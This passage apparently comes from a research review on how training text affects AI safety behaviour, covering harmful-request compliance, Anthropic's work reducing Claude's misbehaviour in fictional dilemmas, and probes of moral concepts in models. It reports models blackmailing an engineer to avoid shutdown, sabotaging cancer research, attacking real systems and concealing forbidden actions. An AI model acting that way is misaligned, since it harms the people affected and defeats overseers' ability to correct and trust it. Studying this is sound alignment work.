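Every model went through safety training and then further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The finished models were then tested on how often they complied with harmful requests.

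| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Adding a warning tag to harmful passages during pretraining, and steering the model away from text likely to carry the tag, reduced the figure to about 8%.

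The refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain. Moral education was added last, and its articles were reworked from the refusals, so its benefit might have been larger or smaller on its own. The test measures whether a model refuses, which is only a small part of moral judgment. A model that refused anything alarming could score well without being able to judge who was at fault in a dispute over rent.

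Training only on the safest text made these models worse, whereas removing text about AI made Tice and colleagues' models better. The results probably differ because the two tests depend on different content in the training text. A model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it, which is harder if it has seldom read about harm. But a model asked what an AI would do can rely on other expectations if it has seldom read about AI. Filtering out objectionable pages, as Google's researchers did for C4, may therefore also remove text that could teach a model what people object to.

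### Good reasons in small amounts

The most direct evidence that the amount of text can be a poor guide to its effect on behavior comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to prevent misbehavior by Claude in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different texts and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

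| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

More examples of the same kind helped, but the choice of text mattered much more. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would serve a reasonable goal, and Claude offers a considered answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, even though the advice data resembled the test much less. The model trained on it also behaved better on a broader audit.

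Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. As a last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of 1%. A moral classifier could easily give both versions of the data the same score, because both consist of ethical advice on the same problems.

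In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Fiction helped here but had little effect in the work by Tice and colleagues. This may be because Anthropic's stories narrate the character's reasons and inner life, but the models and tests also differed.

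The character's identity also seems to matter. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Text that shapes how a model acts in one role may not shape how it acts in another, which is another reason to be cautious about text that depicts only humans.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about Anthropic's experience. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model since Claude Opus 4.5.

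The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data, and the effects of training on several of them, including the most obvious one, did not carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Their best results show that training on moral reasons can carry over. Lindsey's statement is about how often it does, and a general assessment is better evidence of that than a few successful datasets.

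These results also don't mean that 3 million tokens are enough to teach ethics. Claude had already read a vast amount of human writing, and it could presumably follow the advice only because it already understood promises, privacy and blackmail. The extra training may mainly have taught the model which parts of its knowledge should guide its conduct. None of these experiments varied the amount of moral text from which the model first acquired that knowledge, so they don't show how much it needed.

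### Moral concepts inside the models

Researchers can check whether a model has acquired moral concepts by examining its internal representations. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) uses those of BERT, an early language model, to compute moral scores for phrases, and compares the scores with people's answers. It concludes that BERT picked up human-like moral norms without being explicitly trained on them.

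Later studies look for separate moral concerns. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. At each layer, a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To find a direction for care, the researchers averaged the points for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios:

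**v** = (average of care scenarios) − (average of other scenarios).

They then measured how far comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus lay along each direction. The directions separated comments with a given moral label from the rest, although the models never saw the labels. Adding a multiple of **v** to a model's internal numbers while it was answering shifted its moral judgments in the expected way. The directions were already present in base models, so they came from pretraining. Post-training changed only some of them.

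In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of six moral foundations (the usual five and liberty) on the internal activations of three models from the Allen Institute for AI. The six resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the models seem to represent the foundations as distinct but related. This structure appeared early in pretraining.

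The study found no sign of the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. But six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The dataset was also small, with 32 sentence pairs to train each classifier.

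Like the dictionaries and classifiers built on moral foundations theory, both studies could find only the concerns that the researchers had chosen in advance.

These studies show that models learn moral distinctions from pretraining text, but they provide little evidence about how much text it takes. To interpret their findings, Yu and colleagues drew 50,000 web documents at a time from FineWeb and read the passages that most strongly activated a given feature of the model. Like vector similarity, this method ranks passages but doesn't measure what share of the corpus is value-laden.

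Saved copies of a model from different points in training could give an upper limit on how much moral text it needs to learn a moral distinction. If the distinction first appears after *T* tokens, and a share *p* of the text up to then is moral, the model needed at most *pT* moral tokens, along with everything else it had trained on. If *T* were 50 billion and *p* were 4%, the limit would be 2 billion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson used a model with 37 saved copies from early in its training, so *T* is easy to narrow down. However, *p* is still unknown, and only a count of the corpus can provide it.

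To test whether less moral text would be enough, researchers would have to remove it from the corpus, which is hard to do accurately. Suppose 4% of a 500-billion-token corpus is moral text, and they remove everything flagged by a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. They would discard 40 billion tokens, 24 billion of them by mistake, and about 4 billion tokens of moral text would remain. That is three times the middle estimate for r/AmItheAsshole in Dolma. They would also need to train a second model on the original corpus with 40 billion random tokens removed, to show whether any change came from removing moral text or just from having less text.

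Tice and colleagues estimate that their own runs cost roughly $35,000 per model. At that price, three runs on each of three versions of the corpus would cost about $315,000. If the model trained on less moral text judged unfamiliar conflicts just as well, 4 billion tokens may be plenty, or models may learn much of their morality from passages that the classifier does not label as moral.
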